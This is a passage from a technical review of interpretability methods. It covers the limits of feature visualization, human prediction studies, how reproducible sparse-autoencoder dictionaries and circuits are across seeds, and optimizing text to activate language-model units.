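In *Don't trust your eyes* (2024, first posted in 2023), Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues proved a general version of this point. They treat a unit as a function that gives every image a response between 0 and 1. A perfect visualization consists of the images with the highest and lowest responses, along with both response values. A person or program then applies some rule to these four items to predict the response to a new image.

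If we predict the midpoint between the lowest and highest responses for every image, the error never exceeds half the range. The theorem states that no rule can guarantee a smaller error. For any rule, some function with the same maximum and minimum differs from the prediction by at least half the range at some input.

The proof is easiest to follow when the input is a single number. Suppose the response is lowest, at 0, when the input is 0.2, and highest, at 1, when the input is 0.8. Function A stays at 0 until the input reaches 0.5, then climbs in a straight line to 1 at 0.8. Function B climbs from 0 at 0.2 to 1 at 0.5, then stays there. Both fit the four facts, but at 0.5 the response is 0 for A and 1 for B. Any prediction for that point is therefore off by at least 0.5 for one of them, and the four facts aren't enough to determine whether the response there is closer to the maximum or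 the minimum.

Extra knowledge about the function helps surprisingly little:

| What we know about the function | Can we predict responses, even roughly? | Can we tell which extreme a response is closer to? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It is a neural network | No | No |
| It is a neural network trained to minimize average error | No | No |
| It consists of straight pieces | No | No |
| It is monotonic (it never changes direction) | No | No |
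| It is convex (it curves only upwards) | No | No |
| Its slope never exceeds a known limit | No | Only if the limit is small |
| It is linear plus a constant, with several inputs | No | No |
| It is linear plus a constant, with one input | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

"No" means there is no guarantee, so a prediction may still be right. For convex functions, the proof guarantees an error of only a quarter of the range instead of half. With several inputs, the maximum and minimum identify some linear functions exactly but leave others undetermined.

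### Whether a complete set of peaks is enough

The theorem covers one maximum and one minimum, while a good set of restarts finds many local maxima. Geirhos and colleagues point out that even many maxima don't make prediction possible in general, because two simple functions can share the same five or ten local maxima and still behave very differently near them.

With one input, a complete list of peaks does limit how high a continuous response can go between them. The response can't rise above the taller of two neighbouring peaks, or there would be another peak between them, but it can fall to any level below. Suppose two functions both have peaks of 10 at inputs 2 and 8 and no others. The first dips only to 9.9 between the peaks, and the second drops to 0 almost immediately on either side of each peak. At an input of 5, the first function's response is 9.9 and the second's is 0. A complete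 and correct list of peak positions and heights is the same for both functions because it leaves out the peaks' widths, which determine the response to a photograph that only loosely resembles a peak.

A limit on the slope would supply part of this. If the response can't change by more than 2 per unit of distance, an input at a distance of 1 from a peak of height 10 must have a response of at least 8. At a distance of 4 the guaranteed minimum is only 2, and from 5 onwards it is zero or less, which adds no information if the response is never negative.

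The theorem for one input shows that, when only the maximum and minimum are known, the limit helps if and only if it is less than twice the average slope between those two points. In the example with functions A and B, the average slope is 1/0.6, or about 1.7, so any limit below 3.3 would rule out both functions.

For images, the guarantee rarely extends far enough from the known points to be useful. By calculation, it would take at least 2^150,000 known points to put every 224 × 224 colour image within a quarter of the brightness range of one of them at every pixel. The slopes are also steep in places. Vrabel and colleagues, for example, removed a large barrier between two photographs with a nearly invisible change. A limit that holds for all inputs has to allow for these steep places, so it is too loose to be informative about most photographs.

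Functions like A and B might be rare in networks trained on photographs, in which case these results would describe only the worst case. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that how often training produces such functions is an open problem. They argue, however, that the counterexamples are simple functions, which training could easily learn, and that you can't tell from a visualization alone whether a given unit is one of the predictable ones. Whoever trains a model can also make its visualizations misleading, so an outside inspector has even less reason to rely on them alone.

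There is weak evidence that simpler units are easier to predict. For 84 units of GoogLeNet, Geirhos and colleagues started the optimizer from photographs that activated each unit strongly and measured how sharply the gradient turned between successive steps. Units whose gradients turned less in the first few steps tended to score higher on a test of how well people could predict them (rank correlation −0.36). But the straightness of the whole path had no relation to the scores (0.02), so the result needs confirmation.

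### Whether visualizations take the same route as photographs

The same work includes a practical check. If a visualization of the "cat" output shows what the network uses to recognize cats, it should activate roughly the same detectors on the way to that output as photographs of cats do. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on the class outputs of GoogLeNet, where the correct subject is known:

1. Pick ten classes at random and make ten visualizations for each, using the method from *Feature Visualization*.
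2. Run these through the network, together with photographs that it classifies correctly, and record the activations in every layer.
3. For pairs of images, compute the rank correlation between their activations in each layer. It is high when the detectors that respond most to one image also respond most to the other.
4. Rescale the results for each layer so that 0 is the average for photographs of different classes and 1 is the average for photographs of the same class.

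If the network processed a visualization the same way as photographs of its class, the visualization would score close to 1 at every layer. The visualizations scored close to 0 over roughly the first two thirds of the layers. Their activations there were no more similar to those of photographs from their own class than to those of photographs from other classes. The similarity rose only in the last third. Two other measures of correlation showed the same pattern.

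Visualizations look unlike photographs, so Geirhos and colleagues tested whether other unusual images would fail too. They repeated the baselines with two other collections, one of them designed to contain no ImageNet classes. Photographs of the same subject from these collections still resembled each other much more than visualizations resembled photographs, except in the last few layers. An ordinary change of data therefore doesn't explain the result, though visualizations may be much stranger than any collection of photographs.

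They conclude that feature visualization does not explain how networks process natural images, and recommend it for exploring ideas but not for confirming them. The recommendation is sound, but the conclusion is somewhat too broad for the check it rests on. The check compares all the activations in a layer, including those that have no effect on the unit, and it compares them position by position. Photographs in ImageNet tend to have their subject near the centre, while visualizations often repeat a pattern across the whole image, so part of the difference could come from layout. The experiment also covers only class outputs, in one network and with one method of visualization.

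For a set of restarts, the check would be more informative if it weighted each activation by its effect on the unit, as Dreyer and colleagues do when they cluster photographs, and if it were run separately for each group. If half of the "movie theater" photographs show seats and half show facades, a good visualization of a facade will look only moderately typical of the class. Comparing it only with photographs of facades avoids this problem.

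A high score would not prove the reading correct either. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a unit that detects grass in a network whose training photographs always show cows on grass. A realistic visualization of a cow on grass would pass the check but suggest the wrong feature.

### What people can predict from visualizations

Several studies have asked people to predict a unit's responses after looking at its visualizations. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) was the first to do this for units inside a network. Participants saw reference images for a channel of GoogLeNet, then chose which of two new photographs activated it strongly. The two photographs came from opposite extremes of the channel's responses, which made the task as easy as possible.

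In the first experiment, ten people saw nine reference images that maximized the channel's response and nine that minimized it. They chose correctly 82% of the time when the references were optimized images and 92% when they were photographs. Their correct answers were about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. Without references, their accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing.

The second experiment had 23 participants and compared different numbers of reference images. With a single maximizing image, participants scored about 65% when it was optimized and 73% when it was a photograph. With nine maximizing and nine minimizing images, scores rose by about 7 points to 72% for optimized images and by 18 points to 91% for photographs. Experts did no better than other participants, and participants scored only slightly higher on channels that looked easy to interpret than on random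 ones.

A common argument for optimized images is that they separate the cause of a response from things that merely occur with it, such as a dog's eyes from the rest of its face. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this with a different task. They made two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a channel and covered a different part of each with a grey or coloured square. One square reduced the response as much as possible and the other as little as possible. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the channel more.

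Each of five conditions had 50 online participants. Those who saw nine optimized images scored 67%, and those who saw other references, including photographs, scored 66% to 67%. Participants who saw no references scored 60%. Always choosing the copy that left the main object visible gave 63%. The optimized images helped, but they raised scores only a few points above guessing from the test photograph alone, and no more than photographs did.

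Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel ran the first type of test on a much larger scale in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), collecting more than 130,000 responses about 767 units in nine models. Photographs were more helpful than optimized images for every model. Optimized images were noticeably more helpful for an adversarially trained ResNet-50 than for an ordinary one, but still less helpful than photographs.

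| | Two photographs (2020) | Covered photographs (2021) | Nine models (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 10 and 23 | 50 per condition | at least 63 per model |
| Optimized images shown | 9 maximizing and 9 minimizing, or fewer | 9 maximizing | 9 maximizing and 9 minimizing |
| Diversity term | yes, for more than one image | yes | yes |
| Result for optimized images | 82% and 72% with the full set | 67% | below photographs in all models |

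All three studies optimized the images in a set together, with a diversity term. They therefore provide little evidence about how well independent restarts would do, and none about whether each group of endpoints is useful.

In the 2023 study, Zimmermann and colleagues also made the task harder for two of the models by replacing the most extreme photographs with ones from around the 99th percentile of the unit's responses, which still activate the unit more than almost all others do. Scores with optimized images fell close to chance, and scores with photographs also dropped sharply. This is the clearest human evidence that images showing what activates a unit most may not describe how it behaves at even slightly lower activations.

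Part of the drop could come from groups that the references didn't show. If all nine references were cats and the test photograph was a car, a person could understand the references perfectly and still choose wrongly. Zimmermann and colleagues checked for this by counting how often each level of response occurred. The histogram had a single smooth hump, which they took as a sign that the test photographs and the references reflected the same kind of behaviour. But if cats and cars both produce responses that range smoothly from weak to strong, their combined histogram has a single hump too. To rule out missing groups, one would have to group the photographs themselves.

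### Later studies and the problem of the baseline

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) found a flaw in the two-photograph test. They replaced the strongly activating references with photographs from the middle of each unit's ranking, which give almost no information about what the unit prefers. Participants should have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, apparently because the weakly activating references let them rule out one of the options.

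In the 2023 study, ResNet-50 scored higher than the vision transformer, 83% to 80%, but the order reverses when the scores are measured from these new baselines. Nobody has measured the baseline for the GoogLeNet experiments. If it is also near 60%, the 72% for the full set of optimized images is a gain of about 12 points instead of 22.

Colin and colleagues therefore designed two tests that participants could not answer by ruling out a second option. Participants saw one optimized image, nine strongly activating photographs and heatmaps of where the feature was active in them. They then either clicked where they expected the feature to appear in a new photograph or described the feature in words. The features were directions that sparse autoencoders had found in six vision transformers. In total, 377 participants passed the quality checks.

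The six models scored between 71 and 86 on a scale where random clicking scores 50. People can therefore often locate a feature after seeing this material, but the design doesn't show how much the optimized image helped and how much the photographs did. Participants were most confident about the features of DINOv2, even though it had the lowest location score, so confidence may not indicate accuracy.

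That is a reason to be careful with studies that ask people for ratings. Görgün and colleagues had 58 people evaluate their method, VITAL. For hidden units, participants rated how well each visualization matched photographs that activated the unit. VITAL was rated far higher than the older method, but it works by matching the network's activations for such photographs, so some resemblance is built in. In a stronger test, participants described visualizations of class outputs in their own words. Their descriptions were closer to the correct class with VITAL. Neither task asked them to predict a unit's response to new photographs.

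*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a repeat of the covered-photograph test using Fel and colleagues' method. The repeat tested output units from three networks and included a control group who saw no visualizations. The thesis notes that, because of superposition, individual neurons may be the wrong units to test, and suggests a similar study of directions.

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) uses strongly activating photographs instead of optimized images, on the grounds that optimized images are less effective and tend to be harder to interpret in vision transformers. Its 16 student participants judged whether features were interpretable, so the study again collected ratings rather than predictions.

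The user study in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) is closer to a suitable test for a reading of restarts. Its 21 initial participants looked at five photographs that strongly activated a feature, worked out what the feature was, and then predicted whether its response to parts of other photographs would be low, medium or high. Including a medium level tests more than the extremes. But the study covered only two features, leafless branches and bodies of water, and the two together took participants 25 minutes on average.

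### Showing optimized images to living neurons

Neuroscientists optimize images on a neuron's digital twin, a network trained to predict the neuron's responses, so they need an extra step to check the images against the neuron itself. They can show the images to the animal and measure whether the neuron responds as the twin predicted.

Walker and colleagues tested optimized images on recorded neurons in mouse visual cortex in *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models* (2019). The optimized images drove the neurons more strongly than the control images did. This is good evidence that the optimizer found something the neurons respond to, and not just a quirk of the predictive network, but it doesn't show that each neuron has only one preferred image.

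In work first posted in 2023, Ding and colleagues extended the test to varied images. The neurons of live mice responded to these images somewhat less than the model had predicted, but much more than to control images that differed from the best image in random directions. Without those controls, the neurons might have seemed to tolerate any change of that size.

Bashiri and colleagues use a predictive model of each neuron to learn a continuous range of its preferred images. Experimenters could test this range in animals by showing images from all along it, including some that lie between the images found by separate restarts. If the neuron's real response fell sharply somewhere along the range, the model would have joined two separate preferences into one.

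In *Beyond Pixels*, Elumalai, Bashiri and colleagues (2025) show another way to get predictions from an optimized image. They optimize the shape of a three-dimensional object, then turn it or move the light to see how the predicted response changes. For a simulated complex cell, different random seeds gave stripes in different positions. For one modelled neuron from macaque area V4, the predicted response persisted under moderate rotation but depended strongly on the direction of the light. These predictions are specific enough to test in an experiment, but so far they describe only the model, and the researchers chose neurons whose preferred images already looked like shapes.

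Anyone can measure an artificial unit's response by running an image through the network, so there is no gap between a model and the neuron it predicts. The order of work in the animal experiments is still worth copying. The researchers predict responses first, then measure them, and they include control images that could prove the prediction wrong.

### Scoring each group on held-out photographs

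The same order of work gives a practical test for a set of restarts. Suppose the endpoints fall into a cat group and a car group. If the groups describe ordinary behaviour, each should help someone predict which new photographs will drive the unit:

1. Set aside photographs that played no part in the search, either as starting images or as material for naming the groups. Record the unit's response to each, and hide the responses from whoever makes the predictions.
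2. Decide what counts as driving the unit, such as a response above the 99th percentile for ordinary photographs.
3. Build a test set in which half the photographs drive the unit. Choose these from the whole range above the threshold, not just the top. Among the rest, include some difficult cases, such as cats that barely activate the unit.
4. Show each participant the endpoints from one group only, and ask which test photographs will drive the unit. Give other participants endpoints from an unrelated unit, to measure the baseline.
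5. Score each group separately, and count the driving photographs that no group predicted.

Here is an invented example with 200 test photographs. The 100 that drive the unit are 60 cats, 30 cars and 10 pictures of other things. The two groups lead to different picks, with no overlap:

| Endpoints shown | Photographs picked | Picks that drive the unit | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat group | 70 | 56 | 80% |
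| Car group | 40 | 12 | 30% |
| Both groups combined | 110 | 68 | 62% |

The reading was good for one group and bad for the other, which the combined score of 62% doesn't show. Picking at random would be right 50% of the time, and the 95% confidence interval for the car group runs from about 17% to 47%, so its failure is unlikely to be bad luck. For instance, the unit may respond to cars seen from the side, while the endpoints suggest the front.

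These shares depend on the half-and-half mix. The cat group picked 56 of the 100 photographs that drive the unit and 14 of the 100 that don't, so 80% of its picks were correct. In a collection where only 1% of photographs drive the unit, the same rates would make about 4% of its picks correct, which is still four times better than random picking. A report of the result should therefore give both rates, 56% and 14%.

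A group can fail for several reasons, and a second set of references helps tell them apart. If people predict well from car photographs that activate the unit but badly from the car endpoints, the endpoints are misleading. If they predict badly from both, the feature may be hard to recognize, or the group may contain more than one feature.

If no photograph in the collection resembles a group, the group may be an artefact, or its subject may just be missing from the collection. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* offers a way to construct new images from the proposed description and measure whether they activate the unit. If they do, the unit can respond to such things, but the group still doesn't show how the unit behaves on that collection.

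When there are many units to test, a program can replace the participants by ranking the photographs by their similarity to each group's endpoints. Colin and colleagues note that Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel similarly automated the two-photograph test in 2024, using a measure of perceptual similarity, and that the automated scores correlated with human results. Models trained on photographs can misjudge optimized images, so it would be wise to compare the program with people on a few units first.

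In the example, 32 of the driving photographs were in neither group's picks: 4 of cats, 18 of cars and the 10 of other things. If most of those 10 show the same subject, the restarts have probably missed a mode, and one of those photographs would make a good starting image for the next search. Any new group that search produces needs a fresh set of test photographs.

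## Dictionaries, circuits and text prompts that change with the seed

Interpretability researchers run many searches whose result depends partly on chance. Training a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which gives a dictionary of directions for a layer, starts from random weights. Finding the connections that carry out a task depends on which example prompts the researcher collected. Optimizing text for a language-model unit starts from random words. Any of these can give a different answer the second time, but what varies between runs is different in each case:

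| Procedure | Held fixed | Varies between runs | One draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image restarts | network and unit | starting noise | an image |
| Retraining an SAE | network and training data | the SAE's starting weights | a whole dictionary |
| Resampling for a circuit | network and task | example prompts | a set of connections |
| Text restarts | network and unit | starting words, random replacements | a prompt |
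| Changing the corpus | network and unit | collection of sentences | the top sentences |

Retraining an SAE with a new seed is an ordinary restart in terms of the training loss, which is a fixed function of the weights with many local optima. But for someone studying entry 12 of the dictionary, retraining replaces the unit. Each retraining therefore samples a new function to maximize, whereas restarts on a fixed model sample the peaks of the same function.

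### Sparse autoencoders from different seeds

*Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) compared two random seeds and reported that its training runs were robust to the choice of seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found much less agreement between seeds. They trained SAEs with 32,768 entries on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. Every run used the same 8 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in the same order, so only the starting weights differed.

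Entries have no fixed order, so they must be matched before the dictionaries can be compared. Paulo and Belrose used the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs each entry with exactly one entry in the other dictionary to maximize the average cosine similarity between partners. They matched the directions that detect each entry separately from the directions that write it back into the layer. They counted an entry as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

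Two runs shared only 42% of their entries, and only 30% for an SAE with 131,000 entries on the larger model Llama 3 8B. With nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of a dictionary's entries had no counterpart in any of the other eight. By the formula for unanimous restarts, an entry missing from eight other runs could still appear in up to 31% of new runs.

A cosine of 0.7, an angle of 46 degrees, is a fairly loose match but far above chance. In a layer with 768 dimensions, the best match among 16,384 random directions would have a cosine of about 0.14 (by calculation).

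Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argued in *Position* that much better agreement is possible. Their measure is the average cosine, ignoring sign, after the best one-to-one matching. It reached 0.80 for TopK SAEs, which keep only the k strongest entries for each input, on Pythia 160M with 16,384 entries. That average isn't the share of entries that reappeared, but 83% of the matched pairs had a cosine above 0.58, so agreement was probably higher than in Paulo and Belrose's Pythia runs. Song and colleagues had picked the training settings that gave the most agreement across three runs, so 0.80 is closer to a best case than a typical one.

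The two papers' findings differ on which type of SAE is more reproducible. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap with the older type, which penalizes total activation, than with TopK, while Song and colleagues found the reverse. Song and colleagues' older-type SAEs had many rarely active entries, which lowered the average agreement. Rare entries also agreed less in their TopK SAEs, where the average cosine similarity was 0.51 for the rarest entries and 0.96 for the most common.

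Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, agreed with Paulo and Belrose on this point, although their older-type SAEs also reconstructed the layer less accurately. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and measured how often each entry of one dictionary reappeared in the other 95. About half the entries reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and 8–10% reappeared in at most 5%.

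Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries overlap less. Gerasimov and colleagues got more mixed results. The table gives the share of entries that reappeared in at most 5% of runs.

| Model and layer | 16,384 entries | 32,768 entries | 65,536 entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 4 | 21.9% | 16.1% | 8.8% |
| GPT-2, layer 10 | 3.1% | 3.5% | 4.0% |
| Pythia 160M, layer 7 | 6.2% | 9.6% | 46.8% |

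A possible reason is that a dictionary can be too small or too large. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 entries on artificial data with 80 true features. The dictionaries recovered the true features well (0.95 on the same measure) but agreed less with each other (0.77), because several entries could match one feature well and each run kept a different selection. With 800 true features and 80 entries, recovery fell to 0.75 and agreement to 0.60. Nobody knows how many features a real layer has, so it's hard to predict whether changing the dictionary's size will raise or lower agreement.

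### Unstable entries that share a subspace

Gerasimov and colleagues found that many entries that never reappear share a structure, even though they look like noise. These entries occupy fewer dimensions of the layer than the stable entries do, and the main directions they span in one dictionary also describe the unstable entries of other dictionaries well.

The researchers showed how this can happen with an artificial example of 100 features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the features in a single plane. The 80 features outside the plane reappeared in nearly every run, but those in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time, because many sets of directions describe a plane about equally well. As with the complex cell, the separate endpoints hide the continuous range that contains them.

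The unstable entries matter less, at least for reconstruction. Removing them reduced its accuracy only slightly, while removing a quarter as many stable entries reduced it far more. But how easy an entry is to interpret is a poor guide to whether it will reappear. In Paulo and Belrose's work, the description of an entry for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations scored 0.865 out of 1, but the entry's cosine similarity with its partner in the other dictionary was only 0.10. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Very few entries reappeared, yet automatically written descriptions of the entries could still score highly.

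### Archetypal SAE

One remedy is to restrict where the directions can go. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, first measured the problem in image models. For DINOv2, four TopK runs had an average cosine of only 0.54 after matching. The researchers then required every direction in the dictionary to be a weighted average of real activations:

D = WC,

where the rows of C are 32,000 cluster centres of the data, and each row of W contains non-negative weights that add up to 1. A relaxed version adds a small correction, D = WC + Λ, with a limit on the size of Λ.

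The relaxed version raised the agreement to 0.93 and barely reduced the variance explained by the reconstruction, from 89.5% to 89.3%. Most of the directions that a free dictionary could choose are no longer available.

Some of this agreement may come from a common starting point. In the published pseudocode, W starts as an identity matrix and Λ as zero, so if the runs use the same centres in the same order, every dictionary starts identical. Like sampler chains, runs that start together can agree without having explored much. Fel and colleagues have separate evidence that the directions are meaningful. They made collages of four objects and checked whether each kind of object had its own entry. For DINOv2, accuracy was 94% with the relaxed version and 81% with TopK.

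Combining runs takes less compute. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the entries of several dictionaries, removed near-duplicates, built a new dictionary from the entries most likely to reappear and trained it briefly. The new dictionary had far fewer unstable entries than a single run and reconstructed the layer almost as well. The disadvantage is having to train several SAEs.

### Circuits: many answers even without sampling

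A *circuit* is a subset of a network's components and connections that reproduces its behaviour on some task. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether such an explanation is unique by trying every candidate. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits that gave the right answer every time on their own. Each had an average of 535.8 consistent ways to read its neurons as logic gates.

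Since this search has no random step, more runs can't reduce the number of explanations. Increasing the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number from 38 to 910,000. Circuits that differ by a single connection are counted separately, so the totals probably include many near-duplicates, as they would if a clustering put every endpoint in its own group. But some explanations were substantially different, since two different algorithms for XOR both fitted the three-neuron network perfectly. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates, so spare capacity may partly explain why there are so many.

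Language models are too large for this approach. Researchers instead score each connection by measuring the effect of replacing its signal with the one from a contrasting prompt, or by estimating that effect from gradients. They average the scores over many prompts and keep the highest-scoring connections. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) checked how much the result depends on the prompts by drawing 100 bootstrap samples of them and repeating the search on each.

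Méloux and colleagues compared circuits by the *Jaccard index*, the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in either. Across three models and three tasks, the average was 0.56, so two circuits of equal size would share about 72% of their connections. For GPT-2, the distribution of values sometimes had more than one peak. This could mean that there are several distinct circuits, but they note that a few borderline connections could have the same effect.

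The settings mattered even more. On a task that required completing a date range with a later year, one choice of settings gave a circuit of 28 connections for a version of Llama 3.2, and another gave a circuit of 10. Their Jaccard index was 0.086, which works out to three shared connections. The difference in size limits the index to 0.36, but three shared connections out of a possible ten is still very little. Each circuit gave a different answer from the full model on about 20% of prompts, so neither was preferable on accuracy.

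Better scoring can remove some of this variation. The standard method gradually changes one prompt into another and multiplies the average gradient by the total change in a connection's signal. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, weight the gradient at each step by the signal's change during that step. Suppose a signal rises by 8 in the first half, where each unit adds 3 to the output, and by 2 in the second half, where each unit adds 1. The new method gives the true effect, 8 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 26, while the standard method gives 2 × 10 = 20. Across repeated samples of 1,000 prompts, the new method's circuits often overlapped more than the standard method's, and otherwise about as much.

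Wu and colleagues also found variation that better scoring can't remove. They computed a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts that test whether GPT-2 makes a verb agree with its subject. The sentence templates fell into two groups, and circuits from different groups shared almost no connections. Méloux and colleagues found fairly high overlap, about 0.80, between circuits from paraphrased prompts, but they didn't paraphrase prompts for this task. Averaging over both groups of templates gives a circuit that mixes two mechanisms, much as averaging cat and car endpoints would give an image that shows neither a cat nor a car.

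### Text optimized for a unit

Text restarts are the closest relative of image restarts, because the network and unit stay fixed and each run ends at one strongly activating input. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, maximized

activation − λ × average surprise,

where surprise is high when the language model finds a token unlikely after the ones before it. A larger λ therefore gives more natural text. Their algorithm, Evolutionary Prompt Optimization, works as follows:

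1. Start with eight random prompts of 12 tokens.
2. For each prompt, use the gradient to choose the 512 most promising tokens at every position.
3. Make 32 variants of each prompt, each with one token replaced by a promising one.
4. Keep the best prompt for each of eight values of λ.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for 300 rounds.

Thompson and colleagues ran the algorithm 60 times on one neuron of Pythia 12B. The strongest activation ranged from 2.4 in the worst run to 10.2 in the best. Almost all the prompts with activations above 5 contained phrases like "for example" or "i.e.", sometimes misspelled. Below 5, many prompts without such phrases also activated the neuron, so someone who had only the worst run might have interpreted the neuron quite differently. They ran the algorithm only once on each of six other neurons, and those results could be just as far from the best available.

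Each run keeps eight prompts, but these often descend from one another, so the 60 runs count as 60 draws. Every 30 rounds, a step called a restart discards all but one prompt. The run then continues from that prompt, so this step isn't a fresh start, as a restart is for images.

### What a basin means for text

An image can be changed by an arbitrarily small amount, and it is at a peak when no small change raises the objective. Text changes only in discrete steps, so a prompt is at a peak when none of the changes the algorithm allows raises the objective. Algorithms that allow different changes can therefore have different peaks.

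Suppose a unit's response is 10 for the two-token word AB and 8 for the word CD, but only 1 for the mixtures AD and CB. If the algorithm replaces one token at a time, AB and CD are separate peaks, and a run that reaches CD stays there. If it can replace both tokens at once, CD is next to AB and is no longer a peak, even though the unit hasn't changed. Thompson and colleagues describe this problem for important words that consist of two tokens, where replacing either token alone makes the text much less natural.

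Allowing a new kind of replacement in text can remove peaks altogether, whereas switching to a Fourier parameterization for images changes the basins but leaves the peaks where they are. A mode in text therefore has to be defined relative to the allowed changes. Two prompts belong to the same mode if a series of allowed changes can turn one into the other without the response falling below the threshold.

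A run may not end at a peak, because the search tries only a small share of the neighbouring prompts. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a 12-token prompt has about 600,000 neighbours that differ in one token, and each round tries only 32 variants per prompt. The algorithm picks these variants at random, so the same starting prompt can lead to different endpoints. Each starting prompt therefore has some probability of reaching a given endpoint, and the endpoint's basin has no sharp border.

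Newer methods change both where the search starts and how it moves. Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, optimized prompts for SAE entries in the language model Gemma 2 2B. They found that the starting prompt strongly affected whether a run reached a strong activation, so their method builds starting prompts from tokens that the model considers likely. It also keeps three groups of prompts that don't compete with one another. It reached stronger activations than three older methods. The groups give at most three separate draws, which come from fairly natural text rather than random tokens.

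*ContextBench* (2025) is a benchmark for natural text that activates chosen SAE entries. Cardoso and colleagues describe one method introduced with it, which keeps the most strongly activating tokens and has a second model rewrite everything around them. Because this changes many tokens at once, it can connect prompts that replacing one token at a time does not.

### One neuron, four corpora

Researchers can also skip optimization and look for strongly activating sentences in a collection of text, but the reading may then depend on the collection. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran 624,712 sentences from four corpora through BERT, a language model from 2018. For neuron 221 in the last layer, the top sentences from a question-and-answer site were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia began with a date and described historical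 events. Those from novels described people pulling documents and business cards out of bags and pockets.

People who examined the top ten sentences found an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron across the corpora. They also found patterns about as often for random directions in the layer (82% of cases) as for neurons (80%), compared with 14% for random sets of sentences. So a clear theme in the top sentences is weak evidence that a direction has a meaning of its own. Bolukbasi and colleagues explain that BERT puts similar sentences close together, so the most extreme sentences in almost any direction will resemble one another. Each corpus also occupies its own region of the layer, so its most extreme sentences differ from those of other corpora.

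Pooling the corpora doesn't necessarily help. For 62% of the pairs of corpora, every top-ten sentence from one corpus had a higher activation than every top-ten sentence from the other, so a combined top ten would come entirely from one corpus.

*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that the neurons it studies may avoid the illusion, partly because the top prompts for each neuron came from at least two parts of a varied collection. That is a useful minimum, but the top prompts from two sources can still show unrelated patterns, so it would be safer to read each source's top examples separately.

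### What carries over from image restarts

The limit on unseen groups applies to any independent draws that we can sort into groups, but the draws are easy to miscount. A dictionary with 32,768 entries is one draw, because all of them come from the same training run. The bootstrap samples for a circuit reuse one collection of prompts, so even 100 samples can't reveal a template that the collection lacks.

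Reports on SAE dictionaries also need to state their similarity measure. When Gerasimov and colleagues raised the required cosine similarity, the share of stable entries fell for every type of SAE they tested.

The meaning of the frequencies doesn't carry over. If 70% of restarts on a unit show cats, the cat images have a large basin for that unit. Finding a cat entry in 70% of retrained SAEs shows that the training procedure often finds that direction, but not whether any one entry has a second peak.

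Variation between image restarts is easy to confuse with variation between dictionaries when a study has both. Suppose someone trains four SAEs, finds the matching entry in each, and runs ten image restarts on every entry. Half of the 40 endpoints are cats and half are cars. If each entry gives five of each, every version of the unit has both kinds of endpoint. If two entries give only cats and the other two only cars, each entry may have a single peak, and the matching rule was so loose that it paired different features. The pooled endpoints look the same in both cases, so the study has to keep each dictionary's results separate. A claim about what retraining usually produces would have a sample size of four, because only four SAEs were trained.

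## What a report of restart-dependent results should contain

Bladon and Bent describe their restarts more openly than most recent papers, but their description is still incomplete. They visualized seven regions of the visual system through TRIBE v2, a network that predicts brain activity from video, and ran five restarts of 3,000 steps for each region. The paper lists the seeds, the numbers that fix the random starting noise. One figure shows the 35 images, each with its predicted activation, and the tables use the strongest restart for each region.

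### The replaced face

Bladon and Bent disclose in the figure's caption that one of the five images for the fusiform face area, a region that responds most to faces, is a replacement, "the clearest face the pipeline has produced". They made the replacement because the image with the highest activation for this region wasn't clearly the most face-like. They therefore consider activation a weak guide to how recognizable an image is, and recommend choosing representative images by looking through all the restarts. They add that low-precision arithmetic on their graphics card made even runs with the same seed diverge, although the runs still ended in something face-like.

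That is a reasonable way to choose an illustration. The swap also doesn't change the activation tables, because the replacement isn't the strongest image for its region. But the figure also serves as evidence that fixed seeds keep producing faces, and for this region it now shows four fixed-seed results and the best of an unknown number of runs. The paper doesn't show the original image. Printing the clearest face beside the grid instead of inside it would have avoided the problem.

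Bladon and Bent write that each region's visual signature is stable across all five seeds and that only the geometry varies. For a single region, even if five restarts agree, up to 45% of the restart distribution could still be other kinds of image, or 53% for the face area if we count only its four original images. But if all 34 original images match the rest for their region, other kinds make up at most about 8% on average across the seven regions, at 95% confidence (by calculation). So a typical region probably gives one kind of image under these settings, but any particular region could be an exception.

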